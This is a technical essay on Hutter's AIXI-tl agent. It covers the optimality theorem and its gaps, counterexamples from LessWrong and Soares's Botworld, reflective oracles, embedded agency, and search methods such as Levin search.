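The theorem also gives the algorithm's computation time, including the factor of $2^l$ in its time per cycle. AIXI-tl therefore exceeds the time limit imposed on the programs it is compared with.

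Hutter gives no proof and says only that the theorem is easy to see. Take any program $p$ that meets the three conditions.

1. AIXI-tl checks every string of $l_P$ bits, so it finds the proof of VA(p), padded to full length if necessary, and puts $p$ on its list.
2. $p$ is at most $l$ bits long, so AIXI-tl does not discard it.
3. $p$ always finishes within $t$ steps, so AIXI-tl never stops it or replaces its claim with 0.
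4. In every cycle, AIXI-tl therefore compares $p$'s claim with all the others and adopts the highest, which is at least as high as $p$'s.

This holds in every cycle and after every history, as the order requires. The whole proof depends on the fact that the largest number on a list is at least as large as any other.

Katayama complains that papers on AIXI-tl ignore the fact that no finite number of digits can show that two real numbers are equal. The proof-based algorithm avoids this problem because each claim is a number with finitely many digits, printed by some program.

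The proof doesn't depend on the claims being valid. Suppose AIXI-tl accepted every program with an even number of bits, without looking for proofs that the programs' claims are valid. It would still claim at least as much as every program on its list, so the same theorem would hold for this list. But a bad program could then win by exaggerating its claims.

### From claims to rewards

The proofs of validity connect the claims to something outside the list. Let $p^*$ be the program with the highest claim in some cycle, and let $p$ be any other program on the list. Then

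$$w^{p} \;\le\; w^{p^*} \;\le\; V(p^*)$$

The first inequality holds because AIXI-tl picks the program with the highest claim, and the second because $p^*$'s claim is no higher than its ξ-value. The ξ-value of the winning program is therefore at least as high as every other candidate's claim. This goes beyond Theorem 14, but it is much weaker than a guarantee about rewards.

One reason is that a rival's ξ-value may be much higher than its claim. A program that plays perfect chess and always claims 0 is valid, because its claim never exceeds its ξ-value. In Hutter's order it ranks no higher than a program that does nothing and claims 0. Hutter says that among valid programs the order reflects both the quality of their actions and their ability to justify them.

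The ξ-value is also an average over environments, while the agent receives its rewards from only one. In the earlier box example, a policy that opens box B after a green light can validly claim 3/8, but if program 10 describes the true environment, box B is empty and the policy receives no reward. A commenter in the online discussion *Both AIXI and AIXItl will at some point drop an anvil on their own heads* says AIXI-tl's proofs show that "policies never promise more than they deliver", which is true only if "deliver" refers to the ξ-value.

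A less obvious problem is that $V(p^*)$ is the value of following $p^*$ through the last cycle, but AIXI-tl may switch to another program in the next cycle. In a made-up example, the agent lives for two cycles and can earn a reward only in the second. Only one environment program fits the history, and all the claims below are divided by its weight, so a policy's ξ-value is the reward it will collect. The list contains two valid programs, A and B, which take the same action in cycle 1.

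| | Claim in cycle 1 | Claim in cycle 2 | Reward in cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Program B alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AIXI-tl | 0.5 (follows A) | 0.1 (follows B) | 0.1 |

In cycle 1 AIXI-tl follows A. In cycle 2 A would earn 0.5 but claims 0, perhaps because it cannot finish its estimate in time. Hutter explicitly allows a program to claim 0 whenever it cannot guarantee anything better. B claims 0.1, so AIXI-tl switches to B and earns 0.1 instead of 0.5.

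Theorem 14 holds in this example, since AIXI-tl's claimed value is at least as high as A's and B's in both cycles. But Hutter writes that AIXI-tl "can do every job as well as the best" agent within the bounds, apart from the extra computing time. That does not follow from the theorem, and the example contradicts it if reward measures how well a job is done. AIXI-tl gets less reward than A because it switches programs, and giving it more time to run the same list would not help.

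AIXI-tl also overrates itself here. It adopts A's claim of 0.5 in cycle 1 and then earns 0.1, although neither program on the list ever overrates itself.

A stricter test for admission to the list, which Hutter's algorithm does not include, would prevent this. AIXI-tl could require that a program's claim never exceed the expected reward in the current cycle plus the program's expected claim in the next, with both expectations taken under the universal mixture. Program A fails this test because it claims 0.5 in cycle 1, earns nothing in that cycle and then claims 0. If every program on the list passes, AIXI-tl passes too, since its next claim is at least as high as that of the program it has just followed. In the last cycle, a valid claim cannot exceed the reward still to come, so by backward induction AIXI-tl never claims more than its own ξ-value. The test would have to apply to the programs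 as AIXI-tl runs them, because a program's claim also falls to 0 when AIXI-tl stops it for running too slowly.

Switching also does little harm if the winning claims are high enough. Suppose that in every cycle the winning claim, measured as expected reward, is within 0.01 of the best that any policy could achieve from that point. The winning program's true value is then also within 0.01 of the best, so its next action loses at most 0.01. Over 50 cycles, AIXI-tl loses at most 0.5 in total, however often it switches. In the two-cycle example, the winning claim in cycle 2 is 0.4 below the reward available, and AIXI-tl loses exactly that much. Theorem 14 does not show how close the claims are to the best possible value. Showing that requires Hutter's separate argument that provable claims can approach this value as the bounds increase.

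### Later versions

Hutter's first report on AIXI, from 2000, already has sections on the order of effective intelligence, the main theorem and its limitations. *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter's course slides with references up to 2015, restates the theorem with the same three conditions and the same intelligence order. The slides fairly describe AIXI-tl as selecting the program with the "highest self-evaluation", and add no condition on how claims may change from one cycle to the next.

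*An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 textbook Hutter wrote with David Quarel and Elliot Catt, is a new book rather than a second edition of the 2004 one. Its web page describes it as a gentler introduction that also covers the past 20 years of progress. The older book's summary advertised AIXI-tl's superiority, but the new book's abstract doesn't mention AIXI-tl and refers to more practical approximations instead. According to the chapter list in *new intro textbook on aixi*, a LessWrong post, the book has one chapter on the optimality of universal agents and another on computational aspects. Neither the abstract nor the chapter list mentions a repair to Theorem 14.

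A commenter on the post writes that the new book is less optimistic about convergence guarantees because it accounts for Leike and Hutter's work on bad universal machines. Theorem 14 still holds for every universal machine, because it compares only the values that programs claim. On a dogmatic machine, AIXI-tl may follow a foolish policy and still claim at least as high a value as every rival program.

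### Programs the theorem does not cover

Hutter himself lists several limitations besides computing time. The most important is that AIXI-tl is superior only to programs that justify their actions with high claims. A program might choose good actions quickly but need far too long to prove that they are good.

For example, suppose a chess program needs 1,000 steps to choose a move, and each game brings a reward of 1 for a win and 1/2 for a draw. To claim the reward for beating a known opponent, the program has to work out how the game will end. If it has 40 moves left, simulating them one by one takes 40,000 steps, even if the opponent's moves take none. With $t = 10{,}000$, it can output its move but has to claim 0. A weaker program that needs only 100 steps per move can simulate its 40 moves in 4,000 steps, find that it will draw, and make a positive claim. AIXI-tl follows the weaker program.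 The stronger one meets all three conditions of the theorem, but any positive claim is higher than its claim of 0.

Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, any program finds good actions without some kind of justification. This is plausible for chess, where a program usually compares positions before it moves. But he concedes that it may be impossible to translate the justification into an estimate of the ξ-value in a reasonable time. A chess program might prefer a move because it wins a pawn. To make a claim, the program would have to convert that advantage into a lower bound on a weighted sum of rewards over all environment programs.

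This limitation also affects Hutter's informal summary of the theorem, that AIXI-tl solves AI problems if any computable solution exists. He adds that if some program outperforms human intelligence, AIXI-tl will too, within the same time up to a very large constant factor. But an intelligent program does not necessarily output a high claimed value. Someone would have to add a part that estimates its ξ-value, and the extended program would still have to fit within the bounds on length and time.

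The theorem also doesn't cover programs that never overrate themselves if no proof of this exists or every proof is longer than $l_P$. One example is a program that makes safe claims but also spends 1,000 steps per cycle looking for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the program ever finds an exception, it claims a million from then on. If the conjecture is true, the program is valid, and it is fast enough for AIXI-tl. But if its lifetime is infinite, a proof of VA(p) would also prove the conjecture, which nobody has done since 1742. With a finite lifetime, the proof only has to cover the numbers that the program will reach, but it may have to check them one at a time, which could make it longer than $l_P$.

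This program is artificial, and a programmer could remove the search, but it shows that the third condition can exclude a program that is as good as its rivals. The theorem does not guarantee that AIXI-tl will match even the claims of an excluded program.

The last limitation is that a program must be able to continue a strategy that another program started. Hutter expects a program to steer the environment towards situations that suit it, so another can take over only between loosely connected episodes. In chess, for example, a better player can easily take over between two games. He thinks there is probably no problem if the environment consists of independent episodes.

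However, AIXI-tl compares the claims afresh in every cycle rather than waiting until an episode is over, so a program keeps control only while its claims stay the highest. In the two-cycle example, A's claim falls to 0 when its strategy is about to yield reward, so A loses control.

### A game that AIXI-tl may fail to learn

*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a post on LessWrong, describes a game to show that the need for proofs may be a more serious problem than Hutter's list suggests. The game uses SHA-512, a hash function that turns any input into a string of 512 bits. Computing the hash of an input is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a given hash.

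In each round, the agent sees a random-looking 512-bit string $h$ and presses button 0 or button 1. Whichever button it pressed, it then sees a 256-bit string $s$ whose hash is $h$. If it pressed button 1, it also receives a dollar. The reward doesn't depend on either string, so a sensible player presses 1 every time.

The post argues that AIXI should learn this. After many rounds, environment programs that store each $s$ and calculate $h$ from it are much shorter than those that store both strings separately. They need 256 bits per round instead of 768, so each round increases their relative weight by a factor of $2^{512}$. The simplest of these programs pay a dollar for button 1, so AIXI should press it except when it occasionally explores. The post acknowledges that it has no proof of this and calls it intuitive.

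In the current round, AIXI-tl has seen $h$ but not $s$. There are $2^{256}$ possible values of $s$ and $2^{512}$ possible strings $h$, so at most one string in $2^{256}$ is the hash of a 256-bit input. If the current $h$ were not such a hash, every environment program that calculates $h$ from $s$ would conflict with the history and no longer contribute to the ξ-value. AIXI can determine whether a suitable $s$ exists because it has unlimited computing power. A policy program limited to $t$ steps cannot do this for any realistic $t$, and its claims must be valid after every history, including those in which $h$ is not a hash. It therefore cannot base its claim on the environment programs that best explain all the earlier rounds.

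The policy program can instead rely on environment programs that make an exception for the current round. These calculate $h$ from $s$ in the earlier rounds but print a random string in round $n$, so they fit the history whether or not the current $h$ is a hash. But an environment program might make other exceptions too, such as printing a random string in round $n$ and also paying the dollar for button 0 instead of button 1. This seems more complicated, but it could be shorter in some programming languages.

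Suppose it is three bits shorter. The exception with the reversed reward then has eight times the weight of the one with the usual reward, and AIXI-tl may press 0. The agent then sees $s$, and $h$ turns out to be a hash. Both exceptions for round $n$ lose nearly all their weight, but in the next round the agent needs an exception for round $n+1$, and the odds are again eight to one. The earlier rounds cannot change these odds, because both kinds of environment program describe those rounds in the same way. AIXI-tl could press the wrong button forever, even with a long record of button 1 paying a dollar.

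The post concludes that AIXI-tl handles logical uncertainty badly, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what the agent knows but that it has not had time to work out. A person would assume that the new $h$ is a hash like all the others. AIXI-tl cannot prove this, so it has to treat the current round as special.

A commenter objects that the relation between $h$ and $s$ is irrelevant to the relation between the button and the reward, so if AIXI-tl failed at this game, it would also fail if both strings were random noise. The author replies that the relation can matter. If a reliable test showed that the current $h$ was not a hash, the game would have changed, and the agent might reasonably change its strategy. When AIXI-tl fails to prove that $h$ is a hash, it acts as if such a test had shown that $h$ is not one.

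The author has the stronger argument in this exchange, because the game with random noise is easier for AIXI-tl. In the noise game, the simplest environment programs follow the same rule in every round, and a program that reverses the reward in round $n$ needs extra bits to specify $n$. In the hash game, all the heavily weighted environment programs that AIXI-tl can rely on already specify $n$, so they can reverse the reward without specifying $n$ again. AIXI-tl could still use environment programs that treat both strings as noise throughout, but every past round reduces the weight of these programs by a factor of $2^{512}$.

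However, the reversal usually has to be described too, which would take a few more bits in most simple languages. The exception with the usual reward would then have more weight, and AIXI-tl would press 1. The post gives a plausible but unproven argument for how AIXI-tl could fail. It does not specify a language in which AIXI-tl fails or prove which claims have short enough proofs.

### Is it only brute force?

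One can object that Theorem 14 shows only that a brute-force search does as well as the best program it searches over, which follows directly from trying every program within some limits and taking the one that scores highest. One can also object that few real problems are best solved this way, because most have structure that a more specialised program could exploit.

This description of the theorem is correct, and even generous. The proof works for any finite list of programs and any test for joining it, and each program supplies its own score. AIXI-tl has no way to check how much reward an action will bring, whereas a brute-force search for a number's prime factors can check its result by multiplying the factors.

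The theorem covers only programs that take at most $t$ steps per cycle, so it does not rule out a program that does better than brute force. With $l = 20$ and $t = 10^6$, AIXI-tl may take about $10^{12}$ steps per cycle. A well-designed program that takes $10^7$ steps could beat it in both claims and rewards with about a hundred-thousandth as many steps.

In his course slides, Hutter explains why he wanted a formal criterion for selecting a program and not just a search. If a person picks out the monkey that has typed an intelligent program, the intelligence comes partly from that person. AIXI-tl's selection rule is completely explicit and requires no human judgment once the algorithm is running. The example with programs A and B shows that the rule can choose badly, but it is definite enough to examine and improve.

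Hutter also makes the larger claim that his theory has reduced the problem of AI to "(mere) computational questions". He admits that this offers no practical solution and may seem only to have moved the problem to a different level. He writes that removing the factor of $2^l$ without giving up universality will almost certainly be very difficult. But he considers the reduction a real result, because the other general systems he knew of either relied on further assumptions about the environment or were not clearly universally optimal. He adds that a formal theory can be a great step towards solving a problem even if nobody can compute what it prescribes.

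Theorem 14 does little to reduce finding a good policy to computation, since for fixed bounds it only guarantees high claimed values. The definition of AIXI does more, because it specifies what the computation should approximate. If one accepts the ξ-value as the measure of a good policy, one can look for a good policy by calculating or estimating that value, and more computing power can in principle make the estimates more accurate. But the ξ-value depends on a universal machine that someone must choose first, and that choice can't be settled by computation.

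## What does the set of candidates leave out?

AIXI's list contains every environment that a program can simulate, but no others. For example, it leaves out a box that prints the binary digits of Chaitin's Ω, one per cycle. The definition of Ω fixes every digit, but no program prints them all, and the shortest program that prints the first $n$ digits is about $n$ bits long. However many digits AIXI sees, its total log loss is at most a fixed number of bits lower than if it had given each digit a probability of 1/2.

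AIXI gives no weight to the possibility that the universe is uncomputable. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, regards this as a problem with the prior, since he thinks evidence could convince him of it. Nobody has found a box that prints the uncomputable number Ω, but AIXI's candidates also leave out worlds that contain another AIXI.

### How to defeat a predictor

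Putnam argued that every computable predictor misses some computable pattern. His diagonal argument builds this pattern by making each bit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The first bit is then 1. The predictor now guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. Continuing this way gives 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., a very simple pattern in which the predictor guesses every bit wrong.

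A better predictor would notice the alternation, but the same recipe produces a different sequence for that predictor. If $f$ is the predictor's guess after seeing the earlier bits, the recipe is

$$z_n = 1 - f(z_1 \dots z_{n-1})$$

For any predictor $f$, let $z$ be the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what $f$ predicts. A program for $z$ only has to run $f$ and flip each prediction, so it is a fixed number of bits, $c$, longer than the program for $f$. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, concludes that powerful predictors must be complex. A predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to $n$ bits must take at least about $n - c$ bits to describe, since otherwise its own $z$ would be one of those sequences.

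AIXI-tl can be written as a very short program, so a short environment program can defeat it. Suppose the task is to guess bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess. The environment runs its own copy of AIXI-tl on the same history and sets the correct answer to the opposite of the copy's guess, so AIXI-tl never gets a reward. The environment's program is only slightly longer than AIXI-tl's, but it is extremely slow because it has to repeat AIXI-tl's setup and then run up to $2^l$ programs per cycle.

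AIXI-tl earns nothing in this environment, while a policy program that stored the first 1,000 correct answers would earn 1,000 in as many cycles. If $l$ is a little above 1,000, this program is short enough for AIXI-tl's list, and it runs quickly. The optimality theorem still holds because it compares provable claims. To justify a high claim based on this environment, a proof has to establish what the slow copy of AIXI-tl would do. If every such proof is too long, the program can't get onto the list with that claim. If a short enough proof exists, AIXI-tl must be following other programs whose claims are at least as high, based on environments other than the real one.

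The same trick does not work on AIXI, because the environment would have to compute AIXI's actions, and no program can do that. For the same reason, no environment on AIXI's list can contain AIXI.

### Worlds with more than one agent

If two AIXIs share a world, each is part of the other's environment. No program can simulate such an environment, so neither agent's candidates include its true environment, and the guarantee that the mixture's predictions converge does not apply. Using an ε-optimal version of AIXI does not reliably help, because Leike and Hutter constructed a universal machine on which every such version is also uncomputable.

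Two copies of AIXI-tl have a different problem. Each copy is an ordinary program, so the ξ-value does include environments that contain one. But the copy may need about $2^l$ times as many steps per cycle as any policy program on the list gets, so a candidate can't run the copy to see what it will do. The candidate has to find a pattern in the copy's past behaviour or rely on something the proof of its claim established in advance.

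A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive probability to what the other players will actually do. A Bayesian player with such beliefs learns to predict the others. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a set of policies that is large enough to be interesting and also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate it with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, the first player receives:

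| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. This response is itself one of the policies each player considers possible, so both players have a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

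Adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, can change a player's best response. A player who fears an imminent defection might now do best to defect once and then return to cooperation if the opponent turns out to be playing tit-for-tat. No policy in the enlarged set does this, so the grain of truth is lost. Adding the new policy would create new best responses, which would also have to be added. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment.

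### Reflective oracles

Their solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A question names a program $T$ and a number $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. If $T$ always outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than $p$, the oracle answers yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, the oracle answers no.
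- If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, and may choose at random.

The freedom in the last case prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules allow either answer.

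An agent can use the oracle to choose its actions. Suppose $V(\text{left})$ and $V(\text{right})$ are the expected values of two actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{1 + V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right})}{2}$$

and sets $p$ to 1/2. It goes left if the answer is yes and right if it is no. If the two values are equal, the oracle may give either answer, and the agent loses nothing. Ties are one of the reasons why AIXI is so hard to compute, but here they do no harm.

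This agent is a program that consults the oracle, and the environments on its list are programs that consult the same oracle, so the list can include a world containing other agents of this kind. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that their set of policies contains every computable policy and the best policies for a wide range of priors over the set.

The diagonal argument no longer works because the agent can act at random. An environment can use the oracle to find the agent's probabilities and then reward the less likely action, but an agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability is still rewarded half the time.

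The oracle cannot be computable. If it were, an ordinary program would have a list covering every computable environment, which the diagonal argument rules out. But some reflective oracle is limit computable, so a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on that oracle's answers.

Even with the truth on its list, an agent that maximises expected reward may explore too little to discover it, as AIXI does in the lever example. Agents using Thompson sampling act on an environment drawn at random from their beliefs. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein show that these agents converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone.

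### Yudkowsky's challenge of 2003

In February 2003, Yudkowsky claimed on an artificial general intelligence mailing list that humans can easily solve certain physically realisable problems that AIXI cannot solve even in principle. He promised an intuitively fair challenge in which a human under the same time and length limits would outperform AIXI-tl. Reward alone would define success, so the result would not depend on whether the agent was friendly to humans. He thought AIXI was a good test of people's intuitions because nobody could defend it by promising to add features later.

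Goertzel did not believe the claim. Legg guessed that the challenge would be to judge mathematical statements like the one in Gödel's theorem, which is true but unprovable if the formal system is consistent.

Yudkowsky replied that humans have no advantage in recognising that Gödel statements are true. The formal system can itself prove that if it is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true. People believe mathematics is consistent because nobody has found a contradiction, and AIXI-tl can learn from the same kind of evidence. He expected AIXI-tl to be far better at recognising these statements than humans with the same limits.

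Yudkowsky's argument, as later readers summarise it, concerned a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. A person who knows that the other player is a copy can reason that both will make the same choice. They will get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so the person cooperates. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI-tl would defect because it would not recognise the symmetry.

However, AIXI's list does contain environments in which the other player always makes the same move as the agent, since a percept can depend on the agent's current action. Suppose these mirror environments have a share $s$ of the weight, and in all the others the other player's move does not depend on the agent's. Cooperating brings 1 more than defecting in a mirror environment, and 1 less in the rest, whichever move the other player makes there. In a single game, AIXI therefore cooperates if $s$ is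 greater than 1/2. With no earlier games to learn from, $s$ depends on the choice of universal machine.

If the game is repeated, AIXI may be able to learn to cooperate. Suppose both copies have always defected. Their record fits both a mirror environment and an opponent who always defects. The agent can test which is true by cooperating once. It loses 1 if the opponent always defects, but if the opponent is a mirror, it gains 1 in that round and every later one. If these are the only two possibilities and $s$ is 1/10, the test is worthwhile when more than nine rounds remain. Both copies would then cooperate in the same round, and each would see what looks like a mirror. AIXI-tl could do the same if it had suitable policy programs with high enough provable claims. The challenge is therefore strongest for a single game, in which the human's advantage is knowing that the other player is a copy.

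In a later online discussion, a reader complained that Yudkowsky was judging agents by a few cherry-picked games. The reader argued that for every game that rewards an agent for recognising its copies, there is another in which this ability is useless or harmful. Another reader replied that the prisoner's dilemma is not an obscure choice, since it is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation.

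The challenge does not contradict the optimality theorem, because the theorem compares the claims of policy programs after the same history. In the challenge, the human plays against a copy of the human and AIXI-tl plays against a copy of AIXI-tl, so they face different environments. But the challenge is a reasonable objection to Hutter's looser statement that AIXI-tl can do every job as well as the best agent within its bounds.

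### A trade that requires new code

Soares later described a game in which AIXI-tl fails for a different reason. It takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots carry their own programs in memory registers. The player programs a robot called Rob, which carries cargo worth \$1. In the next square is a robot called Omega, with cargo worth \$100. Omega will trade if Rob has visibly committed itself to the trade. The game lasts five steps, and Rob wins by doing the following:

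1. Rob moves into Omega's square.
2. It rewrites its first eight registers so that they contain a simple program that will drop its cargo.
3. Rob and Omega both drop their cargo.
4. Rob picks up the \$100 cargo.
5. It carries the cargo home.

Omega is a very simple program and cannot predict what an enormous AIXI-tl will do, so it just inspects the eight registers and trades only if their contents have the required form.

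To give a learning agent a fair chance, Soares has Rob play the game repeatedly and keep its memory between games. AIXI-tl still never gets the \$100, because its choices affect only the register that holds Rob's next action, and it can't replace the program that makes those choices. The full AIXI would fail for the same reason, but a short program written specifically for this game wins every time.

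AIXI-tl might correctly predict everything that happens to it, including that Omega never trades with it. Adding more programs to its list would not help, because the action it needs is not one of its possible outputs.

Soares gives a more realistic example involving heat. Rob can cooperate or exploit Omega, but working out how to exploit Omega takes so much computation that Rob's hardware heats up. Omega measures the temperature and defects if Rob gets hot. Both receive 2 if they cooperate and 1 if Omega defects. AIXI-tl runs its whole list of programs in every cycle, so it gets hot even if it then decides to cooperate, and it always receives 1. A simpler program could stay cool and receive 2.

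### Is the wiring to blame?

One commenter objected that the problem is the connection between AIXI-tl and the robot. Every robot needs a part that translates the agent's output into physical actions, and a bad translator can make any agent fail. For example, no amount of intelligence would help a robot whose translator could not carry out the command "move right". If the translator let AIXI-tl's output change all of Rob's registers, AIXI-tl could make the trade.

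Soares replied that the robot might then stop being AIXI-tl after its first action. Proofs about how AIXI-tl behaves assume that it keeps running the same algorithm. Another commenter expected that such an agent would soon damage its own program beyond repair, because it would start changing its code before knowing what the changes would do. This commenter thought the short winning program has an advantage only because its author already knew the rules.

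A third commenter proposed a better translator. AIXI-tl outputs a complete program for the robot. The robot saves a copy of AIXI-tl, runs the new program and then restores the copy. The new program can't access the copy and must be written in a language in which every program eventually stops. So AIXI-tl gets another turn whatever program it chose, as long as nothing else interferes with the copy.

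This would work in Soares's game because Omega inspects only the first eight registers, so the robot can keep the saved copy elsewhere. The proposal refutes the claim that a machine running AIXI-tl can never rewrite its own code, but the commenter admits that other problems remain. AIXI-tl still has no control over the saved copy, and another robot could destroy the copy or refuse to trade until Rob deleted it. In the heat game, the proposal helps only if AIXI-tl finishes its computation before Omega measures the temperature.

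The first commenter also pointed out that humans can't reprogram their brains or stop them from producing heat. Another participant suggested an ice bath and anaesthetic. Soares answered that human limitations are no reason to accept the same limitations in an ideal agent.

Soares's examples fall outside the theorem because AIXI-tl's definition lets the agent affect its environment only through its actions. Soares agrees that AIXI-tl could write the winning program if it ran on a computer outside Botworld. But his examples show that the statement "superior to any other agent with the same bounds" is false for physical machines that affect the world by computing.

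### Agents that are part of their environment

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general problem with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can affect only by pressing buttons. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kinds of parts as it is, and has no clearly defined inputs and outputs. AIXI is like Alexei. It has to be larger than its environment, and its theory does not cover an agent that reasons about itself.

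A well-known objection to AIXI is that it would drop an anvil on its own head to see what happened, because it cannot represent anything in the environment changing its computation. AIXI's defenders reply that some environment programs do represent death well enough. After the anvil falls, such a program returns an unchanging percept with no reward and ignores all further actions. AIXI can avoid the anvil if these programs have enough weight. It can't learn about its own death by experiencing it, so it has to generalise from other evidence, as people do.

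A change that leaves the agent running is harder to represent. Suppose a cosmic ray alters AIXI-tl's memory so that it chooses worse actions from then on. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best action in every future cycle, so it can't represent an agent that chooses by a different rule. Soares thinks AIXI-tl therefore wouldn't pay a penny to protect its code from the cosmic ray.

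A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* who discussed the problem with Hutter says he expects it not to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand as it writes, and so learn a model of its body. The model would cover all of the agent's hardware except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. This is a plausible reply to the anvil problem, since the agent could learn that its body is fragile, but the cosmic ray hits the part that the model may omit.

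Better knowledge of its own hardware could even make the agent behave erratically. *AIXI and Existential Despair* considers a computer that runs an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box, connected to the world by input and output wires. One hypothesis simulates the physics of everything outside the box and takes the signal on the output wire from the agent. Another simulates all the physics, including the computer, and so computes the signal itself. The second may be simpler, because it does not have to describe where the agent's choice enters the world. But under this hypothesis the agent's choice makes no difference. If the hypothesis gains enough weight, all actions seem equally good to the agent, and it may begin to act erratically. The argument is informal and depends on which hypothesis has the shorter program.

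One possible remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions together with its percepts. But an ordinary universal mixture has no useful guarantee for a sequence that includes the actions of an agent more powerful than any candidate in the mixture. The safest assumption is that an adversary chose the actions. Reflective oracles solve this problem because the agent can then learn to predict its own policy.

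In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) abandon the separation between agent and environment. They define a measure of intelligence in which the environment computes the agent, can change its program, and limits the time and space it can use. Under this measure, the contents of Rob's registers and the heat from its hardware can affect its score like any other part of the world.

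## Can the exhaustive list be replaced by a cheaper search?

AIXI-tl runs up to $2^l$ programs in every cycle, after a setup that takes far longer than a single cycle. It gives a useless program as much time as a good one. Several researchers have proposed faster searches, which differ in where the candidates come from, how much computation they need and how much they guarantee.

### Levin search

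In 1973 Leonid Levin published a search method for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the method as running all programs side by side and giving each program $p$ a fraction $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time. The method checks each answer a program prints and stops at the first correct one.

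If $p$ would need $\text{time}_p$ steps to find an answer and have it checked, the whole search takes at most

$$2^{\ell(p)} \cdot \text{time}_p$$

steps. Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps. It gets about a millionth of the computing time, so the search ends within about a billion steps, or sooner if another program succeeds first.

The candidates are still all bit strings, but nobody has to choose $l$ or $t$ in advance. The computation time also depends on the length of the program that solves the problem. A 10-bit program multiplies the time by about 1,000, whereas AIXI-tl with $l = 20$ has to consider about a million programs even if the best one has only 10 bits.

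Li and Vitányi's textbook on Kolmogorov complexity describes a cruder version. Program 1 runs in every second step, program 2 in every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program 30 gets one step in a billion. Hutter points out that this version is slower than Levin search by at most a constant factor, because Levin search is a program on the list. If Levin search were program 100, that factor would be $2^{100}$.

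An agent usually can't use Levin search, because it has no quick way to check a policy. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, notes that measuring how much reward a policy brings could take the agent's whole life, so it could test only one program. *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes an exception called Optimal Direct Policy Search, which lists computable policies, as AIXI-tl does, and tries each repeatedly. This method requires a task with episodes of limited length, such as games of chess.

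### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Hutter's algorithm of 2002 works even when answers are hard to check, as long as it has a specification of the problem, such as a program $p^*$ that gives the right answers but may be slow. For example, $p^*$ could be the standard way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about $2n^3$ steps. Volker Strassen found a method whose time grows only as $n^{2.81}$, and there may be faster ones that nobody knows.

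The algorithm runs three processes at once:

1. The first gets 10% of the computing time and lists all proofs in order of length. Some of them prove that a program $p$ gives the same output as $p^*$ for every input, and that it takes at most $t_p(x)$ steps on input $x$. The process puts each such program on a list, together with its time bound.
2. The second also gets 10%. It calculates the time bounds for the current input and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
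3. The third gets the remaining 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and starts afresh each time with whichever program is then in the lead. When a program finishes, the process prints its answer.

For every program $p$ that has such a proof, the total time on input $x$ is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

The first term is the cost of running $p$. The repeated restarts can use up to four times as many steps as the bound $t_p(x)$, and because the third process gets only 80% of the computing time, the factor rises from 4 to 5. (Schmidhuber quotes a factor just above 1, but Hutter's paper gets no lower than just above 4.)

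The second term accounts for calculating the time bound, which takes $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ steps. The constant $d_p$ is $40 \cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}$, which is huge, but it multiplies a small number of steps. For matrices, the bound is a simple formula in $n$, and the time to evaluate it grows only as the square of $\log n$.

The third term is the cost of finding the proof. It is of order

$$c_p \approx 40 \cdot 2^{\ell(\text{proof})+1} \cdot \ell(\text{proof})^2$$

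and doesn't depend on the input.

In Levin search, the factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ multiplies every step that $p$ takes. Hutter's algorithm does its search only once, so the search adds a constant number of steps. But the exponent in that constant is the length of the proof, which has to contain both the program and the argument about it. Suppose a 20-bit program has a proof of 1,000 bits. Levin search takes about a million times as long as the program, while Hutter's algorithm takes five times as long plus about $10^{309}$ steps. Even if the second term of its time bound is negligible, Hutter's algorithm is faster only on inputs for which the program needs more than about $10^{303}$ steps.

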